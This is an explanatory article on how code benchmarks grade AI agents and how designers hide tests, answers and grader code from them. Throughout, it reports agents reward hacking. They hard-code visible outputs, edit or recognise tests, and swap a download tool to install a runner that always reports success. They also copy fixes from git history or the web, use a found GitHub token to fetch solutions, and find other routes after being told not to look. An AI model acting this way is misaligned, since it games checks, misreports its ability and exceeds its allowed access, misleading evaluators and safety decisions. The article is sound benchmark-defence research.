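# Hidden Tests in Code Benchmarks: Keeping the Grader Out of the Model's Reach

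## How a code benchmark grades a submission

A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks for AI models, with software that scores the answers. The software runs the model's code against tests, which are short programs that call the code and check what it does. The score is usually the percentage of tasks on which every required test passes. Nobody has to read the code, so scoring thousands of answers takes little more than computing time. But tests check only a sample of what the code should do, and a model that has been exposed to the tests can produce code that handles only that sample. Designers therefore withhold some or all of the tests.

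*Hidden tests* count toward the score, and the designer keeps them from the model while it works. *Visible tests* are those the model may read or run. Most models now under test are *agents*, which use tools such as a shell and a file editor to work on a task over many steps. An agent's *submission* is what it leaves behind for grading. This may be a patch (a file that lists lines to add and delete), a set of files, or a whole machine that the agent has changed. A *harness* starts the agent, collects the submission and calls the *grader*, the code that runs the tests and determines the score. Some authors call the grader a verifier or a scorer.

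### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects hosted on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature, and the pull request, which is the set of changes that resolved it. The researchers collected 93,139 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that edited the project's test files. Most of these dropped out when the researchers tried to install the projects and run the tests.

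Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the tasks. In one of them, django-11451, a user complains that the login function queries the database even when it receives no username. The developer's two-line fix, reprinted in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), makes the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

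SWE-bench cuts a pull request in two by a mechanical rule. Changes to files whose path contains a word such as "test" become the test patch. All other changes become the *reference solution*, the known correct answer, which SWE-bench calls the gold patch. For the Django task the parts are these:

| Part of the task | Content | Does the agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Django as it stood just before the fix | Yes |
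| Problem statement | The title and text of the issue | Yes |
| Reference solution | The two added lines | No |
| Test patch | The pull request's changes to test files | No |
| Two lists of tests | The tests that must start passing, and those that must keep passing | No |

The problem statement can also include comments under the issue, but only those posted before the developer's first commit (saved change), because later comments might describe the solution.

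Jimenez and colleagues made the two lists by running the tests on the old repository before and after applying the reference solution. A test that failed before and passed after is a *fail-to-pass* test, and every task needs at least one to show that the issue was fixed. A test that passed both times is a *pass-to-pass* test. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The pass-to-pass tests on the second list are meant to catch fixes that break working behavior. Suppose an agent writes the same two lines as the Django fix but puts them above the code where the function looks for a username under another label, such as an email address. The unwanted query goes away, but a login that supplies an email address instead of a username now fails.

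In the 2023 experiments, the models had no tools. A retrieval program picked some files, and the model read them with the issue and wrote a patch as text. Claude 2, the best model in the first round, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The designer could hide a test from these models by leaving it out of the prompt. An agent, by contrast, works inside a live copy of the repository, its *working environment*, where it can search every file and run programs, so the designer now has to consider everything on that machine.

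Once the agent has finished, the harness takes its changes as a patch. The current code, in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, then grades the patch in this order:

1. The harness creates a new Docker container, an isolated set of files and processes, from a stored image of the task. This is the *grading environment*. Nothing from the agent's own session enters it except the patch.
2. It applies the patch, trying up to four commands in turn. If none of them works, the task gets no grade and counts as an error.
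3. It copies in an evaluation script, which adds the hidden tests and runs them.
4. It saves everything the tests print in a log.
5. A parser for that project's test tool turns the log into a list of test names, each with a status such as passed, failed or skipped.
6. The grader compares this list with the two lists from the dataset. The task is resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test meets the requirement.

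SWE-bench moved its grading fully into fresh Docker containers in June 2024. Before that, the grading procedure reset the repository to its old state and activated a matching Python environment.

The order of steps 2 and 3 has also changed. In 2023 the hidden tests were added before the model's patch, so a patch that touched the same test files could change the tests used to grade it. Adding the tests last is safer if the script first restores any test file that the agent has edited. Otherwise the test patch may fail to apply, or an altered test may remain alongside the new ones. terminal-agent's *SWE-Bench Task Design*, the documentation of a separate project, includes a similar short script that displays the agent's changes, applies the test patch and runs one named test.

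Step 6 depends on rules about what counts as a pass. A test missing from the log counts as a failure. So does a fail-to-pass test that the test tool skipped, because otherwise a patch that made all of those tests skip would earn full marks. A skipped pass-to-pass test doesn't lower the score. For six JavaScript projects, the harness uses a looser mode in which a test counts as passed unless the log records a failure. In that mode, the harness also searches the log for signs that the test suite ran, because otherwise a suite that never started would get a perfect score.

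Each run saves the log, the patch, the evaluation script and a short report. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* distinguishes an unresolved task, where the tests ran and did not all pass, from an error, where there is no result, for instance because the run timed out. The harness flags failures that probably came from the machine rather than the patch, such as a browser that did not start, but it leaves them in the total, so a broken container lowers a model's score.

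The harness grades a submission almost entirely from the log, and the agent's code runs in the same container that produces the log. Because submitted code can print lines that report passing tests, the harness also compares the log with the exit status of the test command.

### Two simpler forms of grading

Older benchmarks ask for a single function. Jimenez and colleagues cite HumanEval, a set of mostly self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve. The grader calls the function with chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. There is no repository to search and no existing behaviour to protect, and if the model has no tools, the grader receives only the text of one function from it. The grader still has to run that text as a program, but a designer has far fewer places to check for stray answers than in a repository with thousands of files.

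In a terminal task, the agent gets a command line and an instruction, such as to repair a server or produce a data file, and the grader checks the state of the machine afterwards. The check can be as simple as one of terminal-agent's sample graders, which searches an answer file for a list of keywords and fails the task if any is missing. Terminal-Bench is the best-known benchmark of this form. Its *Harness* connects a model to a sandboxed terminal, runs the task and verifies the result.

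In a terminal task, the submission may be the machine itself, including any programs, settings and leftover files the agent put there. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Grades the Agent?* that Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the container where the agent worked. SWE-bench transfers only a patch to a clean container. This keeps out much of what the agent could leave behind to affect the tests, but any file the patch adds is still present when they run.

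### What a designer may want to keep secret

"Hidden" can refer to four different things, and an agent gains something different from each of them.

For their size, the expected outputs help a cheating agent the most. Houlamy and colleagues give an example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks in software repositories. The agent has to extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" returns "ace". An agent that has read the test can hard-code "ace" for that input without building the feature.

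Test inputs reveal less, because the agent still has to work out the right answers, but they do show which cases are graded. If every hidden test of the letter-picking feature steps forward through the word, an agent that knows this can ignore backward steps without lowering its score.

The grader code shows how a submission will be checked and which files and tools the check depends on. Exposing the code does more harm when the file also contains the answers. The keyword script includes its answer key, so reading it is enough to pass. If the answers are stored elsewhere, a designer may be able to publish everything else. Houlamy and colleagues propose a system in which only the protected task data, such as the expected answers, and a random number chosen for each run have to stay secret.

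The reference solution is more useful to an agent than the other three combined, because the agent can submit it instead of solving the task. Better tests cannot detect this copying, since the copied code is correct.

SWE-bench withholds all four from the agent during a run, but they are publicly available. Jimenez and colleagues released the finished tasks as a public file that includes the test patches and reference solutions, and the original pull requests are on GitHub. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) see a high risk that models have trained on this material.

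### Three failures that share a name

When a model gets a score it has not earned, people tend to say that it cheated, that the benchmark leaked, or that the result is contaminated. These words cover three separate faults, each of which needs a different fix.

A *run-time leak* is an answer, hidden test or piece of grader code that the agent can reach during the evaluation. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model inspected the chain of running function calls and took the answer the scorer had already calculated. In other cases, agents have copied the reference solution from the repository's history. The fix is to move the answer somewhere the agent cannot reach.

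An agent can tamper with the verdict without knowing the answer. Houlamy and colleagues describe an attack on a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent replaced a download tool in its container. When the test setup later called that tool, the tool installed an altered test runner that reported success whether or not the task was solved. The attack worked because the agent could alter the process that judged its work. The fix is to determine the score somewhere the submission cannot change, and to check any result the submitted code reports.

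*Training contamination* occurs when a benchmark's tasks, tests or solutions were in the model's training data. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the identifier of the Django login task and part of the issue's title, and asked it to recall the fix. The model reproduced the two added lines word for word. OpenAI calls this the exact reference solution, but the published answer puts the lines too high in the function, which is the mistake that would break logins by email address. A container can't remove what a model has memorised, so the remedy is to use tasks that the model wasn't trained on.

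Each fix therefore leaves the other two problems in place. If a designer deletes every trace of the answer from the working environment, a submission can still interfere with the test runner, and the model still remembers what it learned in training. If the grader runs on a separate machine that submissions can't reach, an agent that found or remembered the expected answer can still submit it and pass. New, unpublished tasks keep the model from relying on remembered answers, but an agent can still open a test file left in its container.

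If an agent searched for the answer or replaced a tool, the record of its actions may show it, but a fix it remembered can look just like one it worked out.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The term describes the first two faults well but the third poorly, because a model that has seen a fix in training may draw on it while working on the task normally.

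### Who relies on the scores

According to Houlamy and colleagues, companies use these scores to decide which model to deploy, and researchers use them to track progress and choose what to work on. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers of open models competing for small leads on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked by hand. Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified*, a ready-made version of the test on a UK government GitHub account, lets other evaluators run it.

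Safety work also uses these scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tracks dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software engineering tasks alone as a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy at the time. In February 2026, OpenAI still considered tracking and forecasting such abilities an important part of the framework, but it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores that month after an audit found faulty tests and training contamination.

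OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that SWE-bench Pro keeps the same scheme, in which new tests must pass and existing functions must not break. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, also tracks the scores, partly to ground discussions of safety, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

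Leaks, tampering and contamination make a model look more capable than it is, while a test that rejects correct work makes it look less capable. Underestimating a model is probably the worse mistake when a laboratory is deciding whether the model has reached a risk level, because the laboratory may leave out precautions that the model needs. OpenAI built the Verified subset in 2024 partly because flaws in the original tasks could lead it to underreport what models can do.

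## Choosing which tests to withhold and how much feedback to give

An agent that can run every test used for its score can work toward those tests and neglect the specification, the full statement of what the code should do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write a C compiler, among other programs. One agent ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on its machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only recognised those programs and returned the stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

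Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run picked the final version by visible score, so it picked the table instead. A benchmark that scored only the visible tests would also have ranked the table above the compiler.

### The gap between visible and hidden scores

Zhao and colleagues measure the problem as a gap, the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Suppose a task asks for a small database and has 20 visible and 20 hidden tests. Each visible test checks one feature, such as joining two tables or grouping rows, while each hidden test combines several features in one query. If the agent's database passes all 20 visible tests and 7 hidden ones, the gap is 100% − 35%, or 65 percentage points.

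One of the databases in SpecBench had exactly these percentages. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Together they have 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 hidden ones. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and each task has a reference solution that passes both suites, so a gap of zero between the two suites is possible.

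Nearly every agent came close to a full score on the visible tests, whichever model it used, and the differences appeared only on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for weaker models and longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. The main agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

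Zhao and colleagues call this number the "reward hacking gap", but it can have other causes. When they read samples of the code, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features that worked alone but not together were much more common. Tests that combine features are also harder to pass. If three features each work 90% of the time and fail independently, a test that needs all three will pass only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Imperfect code with no exploits would then have a gap of 17 points. The gap measures how far the visible score exceeds the hidden one, and someone has to read the code to find out why.

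Newer models still score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and applied the same scoring rule to the cases the agent could try and to the hidden ones. Scores on the hidden cases were 18 points lower on average. Part of this gap may come from harder conditions, because some hidden cases deliberately differ from the visible ones to test whether a solution transfers. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest hidden score, at 54.6%. The agents also predicted their own hidden scores, and overestimated them by an average of 21 points.

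The gap between visible and hidden scores can be extreme when the agent has very few cases to work from. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, reports eleven runs that scored at least 90 on the visible cases and averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of the eleven had hard-coded its only two visible cases.

### How many tests to hide, and which ones

Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong result on a share *p* of inputs. If the designer draws each hidden test independently and at random from all inputs, one test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the shortcut fails on one input in ten, the chance that every test misses the fault is about 35% with 10 tests (0.9¹⁰) and about 4% with 30 (0.9³⁰).

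| Share of inputs on which the shortcut fails | Chance of escaping 10 tests | 30 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If a shortcut fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, a designer needs roughly 3/*p* random tests to keep its chance of passing them all near 5%. That means 30 tests for a shortcut that fails on a tenth of inputs and 300 for one that fails on a hundredth. A typical SWE-bench task has a single fail-to-pass test, which a developer wrote to target the reported bug. It should catch more shortcuts than a random input would, but a patch that handles only the tested case can still pass.

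Real tests are rarely independent, because one author often writes the whole suite and overlooks the same cases throughout. If 30 tests are three small variations on each of ten ideas, they may catch little more than ten tests would, and the chance of escape in the first row rises back toward 35%.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) chose hidden tests at random, which is the simplest method. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and removed 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agent could read, edit and run the remaining tests, and didn't know that others existed. They ran three coding agents, all with models from 2025: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

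Fourteen submissions passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics that work on many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. A failed hidden test is therefore a reason to look at the code, but does not by itself prove cheating.

The hidden tests also missed some bad code. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, no hard-coded solution passed all the hidden tests, but three heuristic solutions from Claude Code did. A heuristic might compute the correct answer for small inputs and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. When the answer to most of the tests is 0, the same is usually true of a random selection of them, so the heuristic can still pass.

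If a test suite lacks a whole category of tests, adding more of the kinds it already has will not fill the gap. Zhao and colleagues describe a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed the GCC torture suite, a set of over 900 programs that developers use to check compilers. It scored 83.3% on SpecBench's hidden tests, and nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The torture suite checks only valid programs, so *p* for this fault was zero on every test in it.

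Carefully chosen inputs also help a test suite of a given size catch more faulty programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents received a contest problem and one correct solution and wrote tests designed to break other people's programs. On programs that the contest had already rejected, these suites came within 1.7 percentage points of the official tests' detection rate. Random tests with the same number of inputs fell 10.9 points short.

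*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a method for building tool-using agents from written specifications, and its rule for splitting visible from hidden tests also suits code tasks. For each decision in the specification, the designer shows one basic test and hides its variants. If a refund policy has a price limit, for example, the visible test might use an ordinary order and a hidden test might use an order exactly at the limit. Other hidden tests reword the request, or change an input in a way that should change the output predictably. Between 40% and 70% of the tests stay visible. Hidden tests chosen this way are more likely than randomly chosen ones to cover something the visible tests do not.

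### Open, read-only and hidden tests compared

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested how access to the tests affects cheating, using tasks that no honest solution could pass. It took problems from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench and altered the tests so that they contradicted the task descriptions. If the correct count was 2, the altered test required 3. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

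By default, agents could read and edit the tests, though their instructions prohibited editing. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with two contradictory checks. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one altered value, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the test file. Others wrote code that detected the test's input, or that changed its output based on how many times the test had called it.

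The researchers then changed the access on the SWE-bench tasks:

- With hidden tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.
- With read-only tests, scores on the original tasks recovered. Agents could no longer gain by editing a test, because the grader restored the originals before scoring. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing. Agents could still write code that recognised the tests.

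The near-zero result is partly due to the experiment's design, since an agent can hardly produce a wrong answer that it has never seen. The result shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent would cheat if it had the chance. Gabor and colleagues also object that many of the cheating agents had corrected a faulty test, which broke their instructions but is arguably what a developer would want.

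METR's June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, compared two of its task suites. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks in which agents could see the whole scoring function. The rate was under 1% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks in which agents generally could not see it. METR considered visibility only part of the explanation. The suites also contain different kinds of tasks, so this comparison, unlike the ImpossibleBench experiment, can't isolate the effect of seeing the scorer.

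The models in METR's comparison, such as OpenAI's o3, date from the first half of 2025, and the rates may not hold for current models. Gabor and colleagues report that METR examined GPT-5 in August 2025 and found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) across the two suites.

### How feedback reveals hidden tests

An agent can learn about a test without reading it if it can submit work repeatedly and see the result each time. Suppose a task has 20 hidden tests, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the submitted code can tell which test is running. The number of submissions the agent needs depends on what it gets back:

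| Feedback after each submission | Submissions needed to learn all 20 answers |
|---|---|
| None | The agent cannot learn them this way |
| Whether every test passed | Up to 1,048,576 |
| How many tests passed | About 20 |
| Pass or fail for each test | 1 |

If the agent answers "yes" to everything and sees a verdict for each test, it knows all 20 answers at once. If it sees only the total, it can change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. Most code tests have more than two possible outputs, which makes guessing slower, but a failure message that prints the expected output reveals the answer immediately. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes failure reports that included the expected answers. The researchers removed those answers for their second study and added held-out data.

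Blum and Hardt studied the same problem in machine-learning contests. Their 2015 paper *The Ladder* concerns contests in which participants predict hidden labels, submit their predictions and see a score on a public leaderboard. A participant can climb this leaderboard without learning anything about the subject:

1. Submit many sets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sets that happened to score better than half right.
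3. For each label, submit the answer that most of these sets gave.

Each lucky set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old score. With a margin of 5 points and a published best of 70%, a submission that scores 73% still shows 70%. One that scores 81% shows 80%, because the Ladder also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. Participants therefore learn from most submissions only that they did not clearly improve, and they don't see small gains that came from luck.

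On an ordinary leaderboard, this attack can increase the error in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden labels. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than about (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can make the ordinary leaderboard's error ten times larger, but it raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, the rankings barely changed, so the protection did little harm to honest participants.

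Participants with several accounts weaken the guarantee. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A code benchmark has a similar problem if developers can enter many versions of the same agent.

The Ladder only partly suits a code benchmark. Its proof assumes many independently drawn examples, but a coding task may have only a few dozen related tests. If a task counts as solved only when every test passes, there are also no partial scores to publish. It is simpler to grade once, after the agent has finished, as SWE-bench and OWE-Bench do. The Ladder is more useful for a public leaderboard, where developers adjust their agents after each result. The leaderboard's designer can also limit how often developers submit, or keep a held-out split, a set of tasks that never counts toward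 the public score.

If the agent needs feedback during the task, the designer can limit how many times it can submit and how much detail it gets back. *Autogenesis* (2026) does this with LeetCode, a programming-practice site. The agent learns whether its code failed to compile, gave a wrong answer or exceeded a resource limit, and it can revise its code a declared number of times, but it never sees the hidden cases.

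Even limited feedback can increase cheating. Zhong and colleagues allowed agents up to ten submissions and told them which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Letting the agent stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

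Feedback can distort the work even when it reveals no answers. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, which is code that other programs can reuse. The 222 hidden tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use this library. Without access to the tests, agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 12 other runs, agents could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests, while the agent in the twelfth never ran the tests and passed 161.

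In seven of those 12 runs, the agent had put some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The tests correctly measured the page's behaviour, but none checked that the page used the library. The study shows that this can happen, but with only two models and 18 runs in total, it is too small to estimate how often.

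### Why designers show some tests

Zhong and colleagues left tests open by default because developers can usually read and run the tests in a project they are changing. An agent without tests has to decide what to check. That skill is useful to measure, but it is different from repairing code with a working test suite.

Agents can also learn things from existing tests that the task description leaves out. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests in the same repository. When tests from earlier requests stayed in the repository, scores rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although the tests for the new behaviour remained hidden. The earlier tests revealed when agents broke working code, and they showed the names and conventions that the next request assumed. Some of this help only makes the task fair, because an agent can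 fail with correct code if a hidden test depends on a name that the description never mentions.

Showing more tests doesn't always improve the code. Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features to the visible suites and left the hidden suites unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. A visible test helps most when the agent could have written the right code but didn't know it was needed.

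An agent also cannot respond to a fault that no visible test reveals. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that between 5.6% and 18.8% of solutions that passed every visible test failed hidden ones. In one set of 55 solutions, the agent made no revisions because every visible test had passed, and five of them then failed hidden tests.

These results favour a suite that mixes visible and hidden tests. The designer can show the project's existing tests and a few examples that specify names and formats, and hide the tests for boundary cases and combinations of features. The visible tests can be read-only. If the designer later reveals a hidden test, as TDAD does when a deployed agent fails one, the suite needs a new hidden test to replace it.

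No choice of which tests to withhold will fix a task whose description allows several answers but whose tests accept only one. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine EvilGenie problems that were ambiguous in this way or had faulty tests, but on only one of the 145 clear problems. Hiding the tests would have stopped the copying, but correct answers would still have failed. The designer has to state the missing rule in the task or make the tests accept every valid answer.

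## Removing answers from the working environment

When a benchmark turns old bugs into tasks, each bug has already been fixed, and the agent may be able to find the fix even if the test files are hidden. Copies may survive in the project's saved history, in files left over from building the software, in a newer version of the package on the same machine, or on the public web. A copied fix passes hidden tests just as an original one does, so the designer has to make sure nothing the agent can reach contains the fix. SWE-bench's designers tried to do this but missed some copies, as did several later teams.

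### Later commits in the repository history

Most projects track their changes with Git, a program that stores each saved version of the code as a commit. To build a SWE-bench task, the designer downloads the whole project and switches to the commit just before the fix. The download still contains the later commits, including the fix.

SWE-bench's setup script was meant to hide the commits made after the starting point, including the fix. It moved each repository back to the starting commit and deleted its link to GitHub. But the later commits were already on the disk, and labels that developers attach to commits, such as release numbers, still pointed to some of them. An agent that listed every stored commit, not only those before its starting point, could find and read the fix.

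Researchers at Meta reported the leak in 2025. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) describes how some models used it by moving the repository forward to a version that already contained the fix, then submitting the difference between the two versions as their patch. The SWE-bench team repaired its images in October 2025 by removing the later commits. The effect on scores was probably small at that point, since the paper reports that fewer than 1% of the 500 solutions in each of the 20 most recent submissions had used the leak.

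The repair helped only those who downloaded the new images. IQuestLab first claimed that its open coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, the lab had used outdated images in which the model could read later commits. The lab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

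Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, cites a Berkeley group's finding that 24.4% of the model's runs copied the answer from the history. Yet the score fell by only 5.2 points. If both figures are right, the model could solve most of those tasks without the copied fix.

The same fault appeared in task collections used for reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward when its code passes the tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model this way, found that two of these collections, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, had copied each project's full history, including the fix. A third, SWE-smith, plants bugs in working code. It had left each bug as an uncommitted change to the working version, so a model could use Git to see which lines had changed and restore the originals. The remedy is to make the buggy version the starting commit and delete the working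 one.

An agent may read the code's history without trying to cheat. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug description hinted that the code had once worked. The agent searched the history for the issue's number, found the original fix and read it. A developer with the same task would have done the same. A rule against cheating might therefore not have stopped the agent, so the designer had to delete the fix.

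### Copies elsewhere on the machine

Installing or building a package often copies its source code to a second folder. If the designer deletes a function from the main folder and asks the agent to rewrite it, the second folder still contains the original. *Maco-RL* (2026), another training report, describes two examples. In a set of tasks called CodeWorld, an agent copied the missing code from a build folder. In FeatureBench, an agent took it from a parallel source directory and then fixed the resulting import errors. The developers removed the build files, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel directories.

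Deleting such files reliably is hard. For an early version of ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues had a model write a cleanup script for each project. The scripts were good at removing source code but often missed caches, build folders and hidden files, even after the instructions named them. They did worst on C and C++ projects, because those build tools leave files in less predictable places. The researchers eventually gave up on deletion and instead built each program in one container, then copied only the finished program into a clean one. This is safer because a forgotten file stays in the first container.

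A newer version of the software can also reveal that a fix exists, even if the agent can't read its source. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes a task based on a 2019 issue in jq, a program for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq on its machine was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and began to look for the solution. If a package is written in a language such as Python, the newer copy would usually contain the fix in readable form.

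Task configuration files may list the hidden tests or give the location of the reference solution, and they are easy to overlook because they describe the task and aren't part of the project. Even a task's name can lead to the answer. The number in django-11451 identifies the pull request that fixed the bug, so an agent with web access can look up the fix. The harness can give the agent a random identifier and store the real one where the agent can't read it.

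The harness may also send the answer to the agent by accident. *Avalon-M1* found 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference solution, usually in feedback, error messages or data attached to a tool's output. The developers changed the environments to return only scores, counts and whether the work was correct.

### The open web

When a fix is removed from the local machine, agents often look for it on the web. After the *Avalon-M1* developers removed the later commits from OpenSWE, one audit found that the agent had downloaded the repository or the pull request's changes from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. In another collection, SWE-rebench V2, the agent had fetched material from the network in 11 of the 19 runs that earned full marks. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes the same shift from local history to GitHub.

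The benchmark's own public files are another source of answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on an open model, audited 712 attempts at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A judge model read each record alongside the reference solution and flagged 24 of the 500 passing attempts (4.8%), all on 10 tasks. Five had copied a fix from the public repository of the OCaml project the task was based on. In another, the agent was supposed to recover data from a damaged database but accidentally deleted the data. It then found a GitHub access token on the machine, located the task in the benchmark's repository and downloaded the solution.

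Telling agents to stay away from such material does not work reliably. Yang and colleagues gave four models full internet access but told them not to look up the source code of the program they had to rebuild. Nine model judges read each run, and the researchers counted it as cheating if at least five judges flagged it. The panel flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1% for GPT-5 mini. When the researchers named one forbidden route, the more capable models found another. Some downloaded the source without visiting GitHub by using a package manager, the tool that installs software libraries.

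The judges also disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models with high rates. In one run, the agent read the source code of libraries the program used, but not of the program itself. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. Yang and colleagues concluded that they should block the internet altogether.

Agents have less to look for when the answer was never public. Cole and colleagues checked all 2,912 runs in their benchmark of long engineering tasks and found an attempt to exploit the grader or the task in 38 (1.3%). Those 38 include tampering as well as searches for answers, so the rate for searches alone must be lower. In one run, the agent tried to guess the private numbers that generate the hidden cases, and failed. The highest rate of exploit attempts for any model was 5.3%.

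### How far scores fall when the answers are gone

Jain's 2026 study for Cursor gives the most detailed figures on current models. Cursor sells a code editor and its own coding models, including Composer 2.5, which was in the study. It also runs a private benchmark, CursorBench, so it gains if customers distrust the public ones. But Composer did badly in the study, so it is less likely that Cursor chose the results to flatter its products.

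In the first of the study's two parts, a model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro and judged whether the agent had worked out the fix or retrieved it. The model saw the problem statement and everything the agent had done, but not whether the run had passed. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix. Across all the runs, 57% had found the accepted pull request or the corrected file on the web, and 9% had taken the fix from the repository's history. One agent found a copy of the benchmark online with the hidden tests and reference solutions included.

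In the second part, Cursor ran the benchmarks again in a strict harness with two controls:

- Before the agent starts, the harness deletes the Git history and creates a new repository with a single commit. It restores the original history only for scoring, so that the tests run as usual.
- The harness blocks network access, except through a proxy (an intermediate server) that permits connections to a list of package registries, the sites from which package managers download libraries.

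The table shows the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages. It also shows the change on SWE-bench Pro where Jain reports one.

| Model and effort setting | Multilingual, standard harness | Multilingual, strict harness | Fall in points | Fall on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 20.7 |
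| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 | not given |
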